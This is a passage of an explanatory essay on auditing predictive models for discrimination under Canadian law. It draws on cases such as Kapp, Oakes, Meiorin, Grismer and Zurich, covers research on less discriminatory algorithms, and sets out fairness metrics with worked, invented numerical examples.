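The *Kanyinda* majority would consider overlapping characteristics at both steps, because an average for all women can hide what happens to some of them. Rowe feared that doing so at step one would create "hybridized" grounds that no court had recognized. St-Hilaire considers the approach not new in principle, but finds the majority's use of it at every stage remarkable. Auditors will find this approach difficult to match statistically.

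With g yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2^g possible combinations, or cells. The table assumes 10,000 files spread evenly across the cells and a flag rate of 30 percent.

| Characteristics (g) | Cells (2^g) | Average files per cell | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | ±2.5 points |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | ±5.1 points |
| 8 | 256 | 39 | ±14 points |
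| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | ±29 points |

Real files are spread unevenly across subgroups, and the people most likely to face several disadvantages at once are often in the smallest ones. If each of three unrelated characteristics applies to one person in ten, about 10 people in a set of 10,000 have all three. With five such characteristics, the expected number is 0.1, so there is probably nobody to study.

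Searching every combination of characteristics is also a poor strategy. An auditor can require, exclude or ignore each one, so ten characteristics produce 3^10 − 1, or 59,048, possible subgroups, and thousands of comparisons could look significant by chance.

Following the legal method, an auditor could start from what is known about people's circumstances. Research on childcare and immigration pointed to refugee mothers before anyone computed a rate for them. An auditor of a benefits tool could ask community groups and front-line staff which recipients have the most trouble, use their answers to choose a few combinations of characteristics, and pool several years of files. Where the numbers are still too small, interviews can provide evidence. One study behind the expert report in *Kanyinda* drew on interviews with only 19 mothers, far too few to estimate a rate but enough to learn how a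 lack of daycare affected them.

### Programs that help a disadvantaged group

An auditor who finds a discriminatory effect may recommend treating groups differently to correct it. Section 15(2) allows governments to do this in some circumstances. In *R. v. Kapp*, a commentary on the case of the same name, Moreau (2018) writes that before the decision, courts mostly used section 15(2) to help interpret section 15(1).

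*Kapp* concerned a federal program to involve Aboriginal people in commercial fishing. The Centre for Constitutional Studies explains that the government gave three Aboriginal bands a communal licence, with the exclusive right to fish for salmon in the Fraser River for 24 hours. Mostly non-Aboriginal fishers challenged it and lost. The Court gave section 15(2) an independent role: once a claimant proves a distinction, the government can defeat the claim by showing that

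1. the program has a genuine purpose of relieving disadvantage, and
2. it targets a disadvantaged group identified by a listed or analogous ground.

Courts are fairly deferential about the first requirement, but the government must have had rational grounds for thinking the program would help. The program may have other purposes. If it is part of a larger scheme, section 15(2) protects only distinctions that serve and are necessary to the helpful purpose. A government may also help one disadvantaged group without helping all the others. In *Alberta v. Cunningham* (2011), the Court upheld a law that let Métis settlements exclude people with Indian status, though it stressed that the law was meant to preserve Métis identity and self-government.

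### Would different thresholds qualify?

Suppose a federal department interviews applicants who score at least 70 on a hiring model, and lowers the threshold to 65 for Indigenous applicants. If the department did this to reduce their under-representation and had reason to expect it to help, it would have a good argument under section 15(2). Its argument would be weaker if it only wanted to improve a figure in its annual report. It could not use section 15(2) against Indigenous applicants who complained that the model still underrated them, because the provision does not block claims by the people a program is meant to help.

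Some adjustments satisfy a metric without relieving any disadvantage. For example, if the overpayment agency equalized its false positive rates by wrongly flagging more married recipients, the change should fail the first requirement.

Reweighting is less direct. A developer gives some training records more influence, perhaps because the data contain few Indigenous applicants, and then applies one model and one threshold to everyone. Two applicants with identical files get the same score, so there may be no distinction for section 15(2) to protect. If the reweighted model disadvantages another protected group, that group could still bring a claim based on the model's effects.

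The leading cases on section 15(2) concern matters like fishing and Métis settlements, so applying them to thresholds is an argument by analogy. European courts have been much stricter. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union allows an employer to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man only if the preference is not automatic and individual circumstances can override it. The court rejected a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Separate thresholds for men and women look much like that policy, because a man and a woman with the same score can get different results.

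Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections are not positive action, the European term for affirmative action. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral. Suppose a model learns from supervisors' ratings that understate women's performance by five points. A woman who scores 65 is then as capable as a man who scores 70, so lowering the women's threshold from 70 to 65 removes an unfair advantage for men. Women would receive a preference only if the threshold were lowered further, for example to 60.

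In practice, an auditor would not have the five-point figure. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot show how much of a gap comes from biased measurement and how much from real inequality, such as unequal access to training. Forcing equal selection rates may therefore correct for more than the measurement bias. They prefer to fix the measurement, for example by choosing a better label. They also see promise in giving a minority group more weight when training the model, which can improve accuracy for that group without hurting others, but they warn that this can distort risk scores if the groups' base rates differ.

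European employers have a strong reason to want this argument to succeed, since positive action is an exception to equal treatment there. The label "positive action" matters less to Canadian governments, because under *Kapp* programs that relieve disadvantage are an expression of equality. But section 15(2) only permits a government to help, while section 15(1) may require a correction that is needed to stop a system from discriminating. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about the dating app Breeze, whose developers asked whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute told them that this would not be preferential treatment and that they had to take measures.

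### Does substantive equality have limits?

Justices Brown and Rowe, dissenting in *Fraser*, objected that substantive equality has no clear limits. They argued that judges can use the idea to impose their own policy preferences on elected governments if it does not specify how much inequality a law must remove. Slaw's *Dissecting the Majority and Dissenting Opinions in Fraser* traces the split to the judges' different views on the nature of equality, the law's relation to its social context, and the role of courts.

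The history of step two gives the objection some force. The Court reworded the step repeatedly over 21 years, and in *Kanyinda* a majority and a dissenter drew opposite conclusions from the same record, as two competent auditors also could.

Justice Abella, writing for the majority in *Fraser*, accused the dissenters of trying to unravel an earlier decision. Koshan and Watson Hamilton (2020) took up this charge in the title of their commentary. Her test does have limits, since a claim can fail at step two, as in *Weatherall*, and the government can still justify the result. Justice Rowe, who dissented in *Fraser*, later applied the test in *Kanyinda* and found discrimination, while urging courts to apply it "carefully and methodically".

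Formal equality also requires judgment, as McIntyre's objection in *Andrews* showed. Mathen thinks a less strict division between formal and substantive equality would help reveal what the judges really disagree about.

These replies show that step two excludes some claims, but they don't show how to decide a close one. An auditor could settle part of the disagreement in *Kanyinda* by finding out how many refugee claimants can pay $38 a day and wait for the tax credit. But a survey couldn't settle whether a government perpetuates a disadvantage when it leaves a group out of a program and the group's position doesn't change.

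## Testing the justification and looking for a less harmful alternative

A discriminatory effect can still be lawful if the decision-maker justifies it, and the burden of proof shifts to the decision-maker at this stage. A government must justify an infringement of section 15 under section 1 of the Charter. An employer or service provider facing a prima facie case under a human rights code must prove a bona fide requirement. Either way, an organization that relies on a model needs evidence about that model, which it can usually get far more easily than a claimant.

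### The *Oakes* test

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test for section 1 in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). As Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains, the government must first show that its aim is pressing and substantial. It must then show that the means are proportionate to that aim. Proportionality has three parts: the limit on the right must be rationally connected to the aim, it must impair the right as little as possible, and its benefits must outweigh its harm to the right. If the government fails any part of the test, the limit is not justified, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Oakes Test* (2019).

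The rule in *Oakes* worked rather like a predictive model with one variable. A statute presumed that anyone caught with an illegal drug meant to traffic in it, unless they proved otherwise. The Court held that having a small quantity does not support that inference, so the rule failed the rational connection step of the test. Mathen observes in *Rational Connections* that this step has since attracted little notice and argues that it is essential to the whole process. The Court still decides cases on this ground. In *Kanyinda*, it found no rational connection between excluding refugee claimants from Quebec's daycare subsidy and the subsidy's aim.

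"As little as possible" is less strict than it sounds. Within months of *Oakes*, the Court was allowing legislatures a reasonable margin instead of holding them to a precise line, according to a summary from Simon Fraser University. A government can therefore pass this test without having found the least harmful option, if its choice falls within a range of reasonable ones.

### *Meiorin* and the firefighters' run

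The legal test under the codes comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999), known as *Meiorin*. Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires for British Columbia for three years, and her supervisors found her work satisfactory. The province then introduced fitness tests. She passed three but finished a 2.5-kilometre run 49.4 seconds over the 11-minute limit, and she lost her job. Men passed the set of tests on their first attempt at about twice the rate of women.

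Researchers at the University of Victoria had designed the tests after a coroner recommended that only fit employees fight fires on the front line. They measured people doing the work and converted average performance into a minimum standard. Their larger sample had 31 men and 15 women, but they did not analyse the men and women separately. A follow-up study had 77 men and two women. The researchers then recommended studying the effect on women, but the Court saw no evidence that the province had responded.

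The average performance of a sample of people who can all do a job is a poor minimum standard, because roughly half of them will fall below it. If most of the sample are men, a disproportionate share of that half will probably be women. A hiring model that looks for applicants who resemble current employees can make the same mistake, because it is based on who has the job instead of what the job requires.

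The Court used the case to replace separate rules for direct and adverse effect discrimination with a single test. An employer must prove that:

1. it adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job;
2. it honestly believed the standard was necessary for that purpose;
3. the standard is reasonably necessary, meaning that the employer cannot accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship.

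The province met the first two requirements but failed the third. It had no evidence of what accommodation would cost, and its evidence about safety was largely impressionistic. It also argued that keeping Meiorin would hurt morale, but the Court refused to let the attitudes of people who favour a discriminatory practice decide the matter. The word "undue" implies that employers must bear some hardship. Relevant factors include cost, how interchangeable staff and facilities are, and interference with other employees' rights.

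### Turning the tests into questions about a model

| Element | *Oakes* | *Meiorin* | Question about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Pressing and substantial | Rationally connected to the job or service | Is the predicted outcome the one the program cares about? |
| Good faith | No separate step | Honest belief that the standard is necessary | Why did the team choose this label and threshold, and did it record its reasons at the time? |
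| Link to the aim | Rational connection | Part of reasonable necessity | Do decisions made with the score serve the aim better than decisions made without it? |
| Alternatives | Minimal impairment, with some leeway | Accommodation up to undue hardship | Which other models, labels and procedures did the team try, and why did it reject them? |
| Balance | Benefits must outweigh harms | No separate step | Is what the model achieves worth what it costs the group? |

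Asking what outcome a model predicts can reveal a common mismatch between that outcome and the model's stated purpose. An agency might defend its overpayment model as a way to deter fraud. If the label also includes overpayments caused by honest mistakes and the agency's own errors, the model does not predict fraud, and its accuracy does little to justify its use.

A mediocre label can still pass the rational connection test. The American health tool that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs had some connection to its aim, since sicker patients tend to cost more. Its developers would have had more trouble showing that there was no less harmful alternative, because they could have chosen a label that measured illness more directly.

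### *Grismer* and decisions based on group averages

Terry Grismer operated a mining truck until a stroke destroyed most of his left-side peripheral vision. British Columbia's licensing officials refused to license people with his condition, however well they could drive. The Council of Canadians with Disabilities' *Grismer Case Factum*, a written argument filed in his case, notes that the officials' vision standard came from a guide for physicians, not from a regulation. Grismer died during the litigation, as Gillespie (2010) recounts in *Determining fitness to drive*, but his estate continued the case and won in the Supreme Court of Canada in 1999.

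The Court held that Grismer was entitled to a chance to show that he could drive safely, not to a licence. RoadSafetyBC's *Driver Medical Fitness Manual*, which now guides the province's officials, summarizes the rule as a requirement to assess drivers' own abilities rather than "presumed group characteristics". The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Bona fide occupational requirements and bona fide justifications* (2000) treats *Meiorin* and *Grismer* together as reinforcing the duty to accommodate individuals in both jobs and services.

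An agency might argue that its model assesses people individually because each person gets a separate score. In *Meiorin*, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a similar argument, which British Columbia's Court of Appeal had accepted because the province had tested each firefighter separately. The Supreme Court held that individual testing does not remove discrimination unless the standard is realistic. It also held that the researchers' group average was irrelevant to whether everyone needed the same minimum capacity.

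The problem is more serious with a predictive score. If a model is well calibrated, about three in ten people with a score of 0.3 will have the outcome, but the score doesn't identify which ones. Two people with the same score may differ in an important way that nobody recorded.

A road test also predicts years of driving from half an hour, but it is more direct than a proxy such as a diagnosis or a postal code because the examiner watches the person drive. An auditor can ask whether the agency could observe the relevant ability or fact directly, and what that would cost.

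### Why *Zurich* went the other way

In 1983 Michael Bates complained that Zurich Insurance charged him more for car insurance than it charged a young single woman with the same driving record, or drivers over 25. The insurer set its rates partly by age, sex and marital status. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the insurer in 1992, as the Ontario Human Rights Commission reports in *Discriminatory auto insurance rates allowed for bona fide reasons*.

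The majority held that a discriminatory rate was reasonable if it followed a sound and accepted insurance practice and had no practical alternative. It found no such alternative in 1983 because insurers needed about three years to collect meaningful statistics on other factors. But it added that the industry "must strive to avoid setting premiums based on enumerated grounds", so the defence was not meant to last indefinitely.

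Justice L'Heureux-Dubé dissented, according to the Ontario Human Rights Commission. Insurers had never isolated age, sex and marital status to find out whether they caused accidents, and she thought that relying on correlation alone meant accepting the stereotyping that human rights law forbids. She also saw an alternative in Zurich's existing practice of rating drivers over 25 by their accident records and the distance they drove, and there was no evidence that this would fail for younger drivers. Her point about alternatives seems stronger than her point about causes. Insurers could hardly set premiums if they had to wait for proof of causation, but an insurer that already uses individual records for some customers ought to explain why it can't use them for others.

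*Zurich* is the best Canadian authority for a developer who wants to defend statistical prediction, but its scope is narrow. It concerned insurance, for which Ontario's code has special exemptions. As the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans explains, insurers there may still distinguish by age, sex, marital status, family status and disability in some products. An insurer also can't observe next year's accidents, whereas British Columbia could have tested Grismer's driving. The defence depended on the alternatives available in 1983, so an agency that relies on *Zurich* has to show that no practical alternative exists today, which recent research on machine learning has made harder.

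### Many models with similar accuracy

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as which records to train on and what random numbers to start from. As a result, two models may each be right about 83 percent of people but wrong about different people, so one may produce a larger gap between groups. Researchers call this "model multiplicity". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a "less discriminatory algorithm", meaning a model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap.

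The idea of a less discriminatory alternative comes from American law, where a claimant can defeat a defence of business necessity by proving that one exists. Few claimants can train a rival model, so Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training as few as seven small models on a sample of the data, then using a formula to estimate the best trade-off between error and demographic parity at the size of the contested model. So far they have tested the formula only on synthetic data. In Canada the employer has the burden of proof under *Meiorin*, so a claimant would need such a method less.

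Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much retraining a model can narrow gaps in selection rates. They trained about four million models on American data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percent between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. The computing would cost about $165 at commercial rates.

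They also offer a rule for when to stop. After t models (t > 1) trained independently by the same procedure, the chance that the next one has a smaller measured gap than the best so far is at most

1 − [(t − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that this bound is wrong. With α at 5 percent, the chance is at most 7.3 percent after 101 models. If the best gap so far is 5 points, the next model could remove at most those 5 points, so the expected gain is no more than 0.37 points. After 1,001 models it is no more than 0.05 points. The developer stops when the gain is not worth the cost of another model.

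Such a certificate would be useful evidence at the minimal impairment stage, but it covers only repetitions of one procedure. A developer could retrain a thousand times on a biased label without trying a better one. Lenders and large employers also use far more data than the 3,000 records in each of these experiments, and Hays and colleagues expect retraining on larger datasets to change the gap less and cost more.

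### Limits on the search

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine the excuse that a smaller gap must cost accuracy. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ sets how much false positives count. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a rule with no gap in selection rates can match any model whose utility is at or below

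1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. In the earlier example with 1,000 single and 1,000 married recipients, 600 people had overpayments and 1,400 did not. With λ = 1, the ceiling is 1 − 0.71 × 0.20, or about 0.86. The agency's model found 75 percent of overpayments and flagged 21 percent of clean files, so its utility was only 0.54, and the agency could not claim that the gap was mathematically unavoidable.

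But this ceiling assumes a rule based on perfect information about who was overpaid. The rule flags everyone who was overpaid, then flags 200 married recipients with clean files to even out the rates. No real model could follow that rule, and nobody would benefit from those 200 flags. A smaller gap in selection rates can suggest that a model is less harmful, but does not prove it, so an auditor still has to look at what happens to the people in both groups.

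Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. It can be approximated quickly, at least by someone with full information about the population. A duty to find the best possible model would therefore be unreasonable, but a duty to find a substantially better one might be reasonable.

### When a gap closes only in testing

A developer who tests 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap will partly be selecting for luck. Suppose every model has a true gap of 8 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of the 100 measured gaps will be about 3 points on average, and the developer will report that figure for a model whose true gap is 8.

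Laufer and colleagues checked for this by choosing models on one set of records and measuring them on another. In the Adult data, which come from an American census, the selected decision trees had a gap 4.5 points smaller on new records compared with the average candidate, and the selected random forests (a method that combines many trees) had one up to 1 point smaller, with slightly higher utility. In a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant reduction.

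The model with the smallest gap in testing often wasn't the best on new records. In the Adult data, it was the best 73 percent of the time for decision trees but only 30 to 37 percent for random forests. In the German data, it was the best in 0.4 to 1.8 percent of searches, and picking one of the 100 models at random would have done about as well. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

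On one view, a firm does nothing wrong by choosing either of two models that looked equally good before launch, but it has a reason to switch if data from actual use later show that the other has a smaller gap. Canadian law could accommodate this distinction, since the court in *Zurich* judged the insurer by what was available at the time and still told the industry to keep looking for alternatives. An auditor should measure the chosen model once on records not used in the search, then again in use, where the applicants and the staff who act on its output may differ from those in the test.

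### What lenders actually do

American lenders have searched for less discriminatory models for years. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one variable at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and accepted a loss of 1 or 2 percent in performance, while others accepted none.

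One participant pointed out that some firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent through ordinary ageing before they retrain it, yet call a much smaller loss unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a disparity. A Canadian tribunal could use the same comparison to test a claim of hardship.

The interviews also suggest that firms search for alternatives mainly because regulators examine them. That pressure has weakened since the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact liability from its main lending regulation, though courts have consistently found that the underlying statute includes it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate can add to a firm's legal risk. Under *Meiorin*, there is less advantage in not looking, because part of the test is whether the employer investigated alternatives.

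### Three models and two legal tests

Suppose a provincial agency screens 10,000 women and 10,000 men for overpayments each year, and 2,000 people in each group have been overpaid. The agency suspends payments for 30 days to anyone its model flags. A claimant has shown that the current model, A, discriminates against women. The agency has since tested two alternatives.

| | Model A (in use) | Model B | Model C |
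|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| Overpayments found, of 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 3,000 |
| Women wrongly flagged, of 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 1,360 (17%) | 880 (11%) |
| Men wrongly flagged, of 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 1,040 (13%) | 800 (10%) |
| Gap in false positive rates | 10 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Extra annual cost | None | $80,000 in missed overpayments | $900,000 for staff to confirm household details |

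Under *Oakes*, the agency could probably show that its aim is important enough, though courts are wary of accepting cost savings alone. Model A is rationally connected to that aim, because 56 percent of its flags are correct, while random checks would find an overpayment only 20 percent of the time. The dispute would be over minimal impairment. Model B costs little and wrongly flags 240 fewer women, so the agency would struggle to defend A by citing its half-point advantage in accuracy. The agency could fairly object that B also wrongly flags 240 more men, which shifts the harm without reducing it. Model C avoids that objection but costs $900,000 a year, and a court might decide that declining to spend that much falls within the range of reasonable choices.

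*Meiorin* sets a stricter test. The agency would have to prove that adopting C would cause undue hardship, which depends on its resources. For an agency with an administrative budget of $300 million, C would cost 0.3 percent of the budget. For a housing charity with $3 million, the same expense would take 30 percent. A tribunal could also weigh that C would spare 720 women a wrongful suspension each year, at $1,250 each. *Zurich* would not help the agency much, because the agency is not an insurer and now has two alternatives.

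The agency could also keep model A and continue paying people until an employee has checked the flag. The gap in false positive rates would still be 10 points, but no one would lose a month's income because of a wrongful flag. Both legal tests allow for alternatives like this, but an auditor who compares only models will miss them.

### Individual accommodation

Even model C wrongly flags 880 women. One of them might have missed a reporting deadline because she was in hospital, and the model treats the late report as a warning sign. Changing the threshold or retraining the model might help her by chance, but neither gives her a way to explain what happened. Under *Meiorin*, the agency has to accommodate her up to undue hardship, perhaps by extending the deadline or having someone read her medical note before suspending payments.

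Suppose a blind job applicant scores 20 on a timed online test with a pass mark of 70, because her screen reader can't read half the questions. If the employer lowers the pass mark to 65 for applicants with disabilities, its selection rates may look better, but she still fails. She needs a version of the test that she can read, or another way to show that she can do the job.

The Supreme Court of Canada has said that the employee and any union may have to help the employer find an accommodation. People can do little to help if they don't know that software is involved or which fact counted against them. An auditor should check whether people learn this before the decision takes effect, whether any staff member has authority to depart from the score, and how long an accommodation request takes. The auditor should also read a sample of refused requests, because staff may have authority to make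 exceptions but never use it.

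## Proposals to turn the legal standard into a statistical test

An auditor who follows the law has to decide whom to compare, how serious a burden is and when the cost of an alternative is too high. Developers would prefer a number they can check before launch. Some scholars have designed statistics to track the legal standard more closely than the usual fairness metrics do. Others think one existing metric is enough, and still others think no metric can be. Most wrote about European, English or American law, so a Canadian auditor has to check their proposals against the two-step test.

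### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell studied how courts apply European Union discrimination law. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, which statistics to accept and how large a gap matters, and the law deliberately leaves them this freedom. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and argue that nobody can write it into software. A developer who fixes a metric and a threshold in code makes choices that belong to a court. Justice Abella took a similar view in *Fraser* when she declined to set a minimum level of disparity.

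They don't want to leave everything to intuition, though. Someone whose manager makes sexist remarks has a reason to suspect discrimination, while someone who never sees a job advertisement has none. And if there is no standard evidence, an organization can report whichever metric flatters it. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that everyone report conditional demographic disparity, which they adapted from earlier work in computer science. The analyst first sorts people by some characteristic R, such as education, and then calculates two shares for each value of R:

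A_R = the protected group's share of the people with R who got the favourable result

D_R = the protected group's share of the people with R who got the unfavourable result

A disparity exists if D_R is greater than A_R. The two shares are equal only when the protected group and everyone else with the same R have the same selection rate, so the test applies demographic parity separately to each value of R.

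In an invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to be supervisors, and a tool draws up the shortlist.

| Applicants | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's share of those shortlisted (A) | Women's share of those rejected (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 360 of 1,000 | 520 of 1,000 | 41% | 57% |
| Always worked full-time | 240 of 400 | 480 of 800 | 33% | 33% |
| Have worked part-time | 120 of 600 | 40 of 200 | 75% | 75% |
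| Passed a skills test | 300 of 500 | 430 of 500 | 41% | 74% |
| Failed the skills test | 60 of 500 | 90 of 500 | 40% | 52% |

For the same tool and applicants, the disparity disappears if R is part-time work but remains if R is the skills test. Among people who passed the test, it is larger than before.

The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women who applied. In published figures for six departments, women made up 32 percent of those admitted and 46 percent of those rejected. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When Wachter and colleagues calculated the shares for each department and averaged them, weighting by number of applicants, women made up 42 percent of those admitted and 40 percent of those rejected.

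### Who chooses the variable?

Wachter and colleagues would have courts decide which characteristics are reasonable to condition on and how much disparity is too much. They recommend reporting the size of the disparity rather than its statistical significance, because a trivial gap becomes statistically significant once a system has processed millions of people. They also warn against trying every possible combination of characteristics to condition on, since some will show a disparity by chance.

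Developers have to choose R long before a case reaches court. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tried the measure on three datasets in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*. They had no experts to consult, so they chose R arbitrarily, using prior convictions for the COMPAS data on reoffending. They then trained a model on the COMPAS data under a constraint that pushed it towards demographic parity between Black and white defendants. On a scale where 1 means equality, demographic parity improved from 0.72 to 0.82, but the conditional measure worsened from 0.71 to 0.57.

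Whether that model became fairer depends on what prior convictions measure. If they reflect only what people did, comparing defendants with similar records is reasonable. But if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, conditioning on convictions hides part of the inequality. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues make a similar point about the law school data, where they conditioned on grades that may reflect past inequality.

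Conditioning on job-sharing would have hidden the disparity in *Fraser*. In *Kanyinda*, conditioning on refugee claimant status would have made the measure impossible to calculate, because the denominator of A_R would have been zero.

In the shortlist example, the employer may have a good reason to prefer applicants who have always worked full-time, but under Canadian law the employer bears the burden of proving it. An auditor who conditions on part-time work at step one also accepts that reason before anyone has defended it. The conditional comparison is better used later, to test the justification.

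The conditional figures can still show where a gap arises. At Berkeley, they point to the number of places each department had rather than to the departments' choices among their own applicants. But they cannot be used to assess step two, because the formula gives the same result whether or not the group that loses out is already disadvantaged. Wachter and colleagues accept that the formula cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal.

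### Discrimination as a decision problem

Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, start with the decision itself. In their model, a decision-maker chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

a* = the action a that maximizes Σ u(y, a) × p(y | x), summed over every outcome y

For a bank, a is whether to lend, y is whether the customer repays, u is what each combination of a and y is worth to the bank, and p is the probability of each outcome for a customer with features x. A protected ground can affect the decision in two ways. The bank may value the same loan less when the customer belongs to a certain group, which changes u. The bank's estimates of p may also differ between groups, perhaps because the groups really differ, or because the model is worse at predicting one of them.

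To separate real differences from mistakes, Sargeant and Magnusson define the estimation error for each person:

ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true)

Here p̂ is the model's estimate, and x_true includes everything relevant about the person, whether or not anyone recorded it. "Conditional estimation parity" requires the average error to be the same for every protected group among people with the same legitimate features:

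E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

The protected characteristic is x_p, the legitimate features are x_l, and E means the average.

Suppose that among borrowers with the same income and debts, 8 percent of women and 12 percent of men will default. A model that predicts a 12 percent risk for everyone treats the sexes identically, but it overestimates women's risk by four percentage points and violates conditional estimation parity. A model that predicts 8 percent for women and 12 percent for men satisfies that test. Sargeant and Magnusson hold modellers responsible for errors like the first model's, and warn that forcing equal predictions where a real difference exists can hurt the protected group.

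These proposals assume that a true process generates the outcomes, though nobody observes it. They also assume that someone can tell legitimate features from illegitimate ones by considering whether each would belong in a perfect model. A person's hair length would not belong in a perfect model of loan defaults, even if it correlated with them. A postal code would belong in a model of flood damage, but not in one of academic merit. For simplicity, the proposals treat the outcome as independent of the decision, which is doubtful for a prison security rating because holding someone in maximum security may itself lead to incidents.

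Nobody can observe one person's true risk, but an auditor can estimate a group's average error by subtracting the share of the group that had the outcome from the group's average prediction. This is much like a calibration test and depends just as heavily on accurate labels. Sargeant and Magnusson include a separate condition for labels that misrepresent the real outcome, but checking it requires better information about that outcome.

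They apply the framework to a 2018 Finnish case in which a bank had scored credit applicants by age, sex, first language and place of residence without investigating their income. Finland's discrimination tribunal agreed that one man would have received credit if he had been a woman. It held that the law required the bank to assess his own finances rather than the behaviour of people who resembled him. British Columbia's licensing officials lost *Grismer* for a similar reason.

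### How far the English model fits Canada

Sargeant and Magnusson build on the law of the United Kingdom and list Canada among the countries with very similar discrimination law. This is a reasonable starting point, because in both countries a rule can be discriminatory in its effects without any intent to discriminate. But English law has no equivalent of step two of the section 15 test. Once a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the decision-maker has to justify it. That makes the framework a better match for Canada's human rights codes than for section 15.

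Canadian law also gives decision-makers more room to defend direct discrimination than English law does. In English law, a policy that openly favours one racial group generally cannot be justified, even if the motive is benign. In Canada, a government can try to justify any Charter infringement under section 1, *Meiorin* applies one test to direct and adverse effect discrimination, and section 15(2) protects programs for disadvantaged groups. A developer who avoids separate thresholds for different groups because of English law may therefore be more cautious than Canadian law requires.

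The formula would have been most useful in *Ewert*, where the claimant could not prove that the tools overestimated risk for Indigenous prisoners. A positive average error for Indigenous prisoners, if larger than the error for comparable non-Indigenous prisoners, is evidence of that overestimate. The formula could not have helped the claimants in *Fraser*, because a pension rule makes no predictions and so has no estimation error. An automated system that applied the rule perfectly would also have no estimation error.

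### Hinsch's single criterion

The philosopher Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, thinks that procedural fairness needs only one formal test, which is predictive parity for both the people a model flags and those it clears. On this view, a scoring model treats people equally if it serves a legitimate purpose and its predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group.

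On this view, the conflict between fairness metrics is less troubling than it seems, because equalized odds is not a valid requirement. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags, but an official who knew who those people were would not need a model. The official knows only that the model has flagged someone, so the relevant risk is the share of flags that are wrong. Hinsch imagines an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff do not know what he knows and, Hinsch argues, need not act as if they did.

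Hinsch defended the opposite view in 2023 and now calls it mistaken. His new position is attractive in practice because a single criterion would prevent "fairness shopping", his term for companies choosing the metric that suits them.

Hinsch does not think a procedurally fair model is necessarily just. The burdens it imposes must also be proportionate, including for the people least able to bear them, and compatible with a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society. A poor credit score, for example, does more damage to someone with a low income than to a well-paid professional. No formula can determine when a burden is too great, so Hinsch leaves that to common sense and a fair political process.

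The overpayment model from earlier in the audit is a useful test of Hinsch's criterion. Its flags were equally reliable for single and married recipients, which is what concerns Hinsch most. It fails his full criterion because an unflagged file was less likely to be clean if the recipient was single. That failure hardly hurts single recipients, since it means the agency misses more of their overpayments. Their actual complaint is that the model flags a third of single recipients with clean files, which does not make the procedure discriminatory on Hinsch's account.

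Hinsch's argument is persuasive about what an official can know when a flag appears. But an auditor works later, with files that staff have checked, and knows which people were flagged by mistake. Section 15 also concerns what happens to people, whatever the official knew. Hinsch's criterion depends on reliable data, too. If staff make home visits only to single recipients, the measured precision may be equal across groups when the actual precision is not.

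Hinsch also objects to the idea of fairness to groups, because he finds it puzzling that a group could be treated unfairly if none of its members was. But section 15 protects "every individual", and courts use group statistics as evidence of how a rule affects the person making the claim. His objection to fixed lists of protected characteristics is harder to answer, because scoring can disadvantage people who share no characteristic the law recognizes. His alternative would let a lender use an applicant's sex whenever it helped predict repayment. Canadian law would treat that as a distinction on a protected ground and require the lender to justify it.

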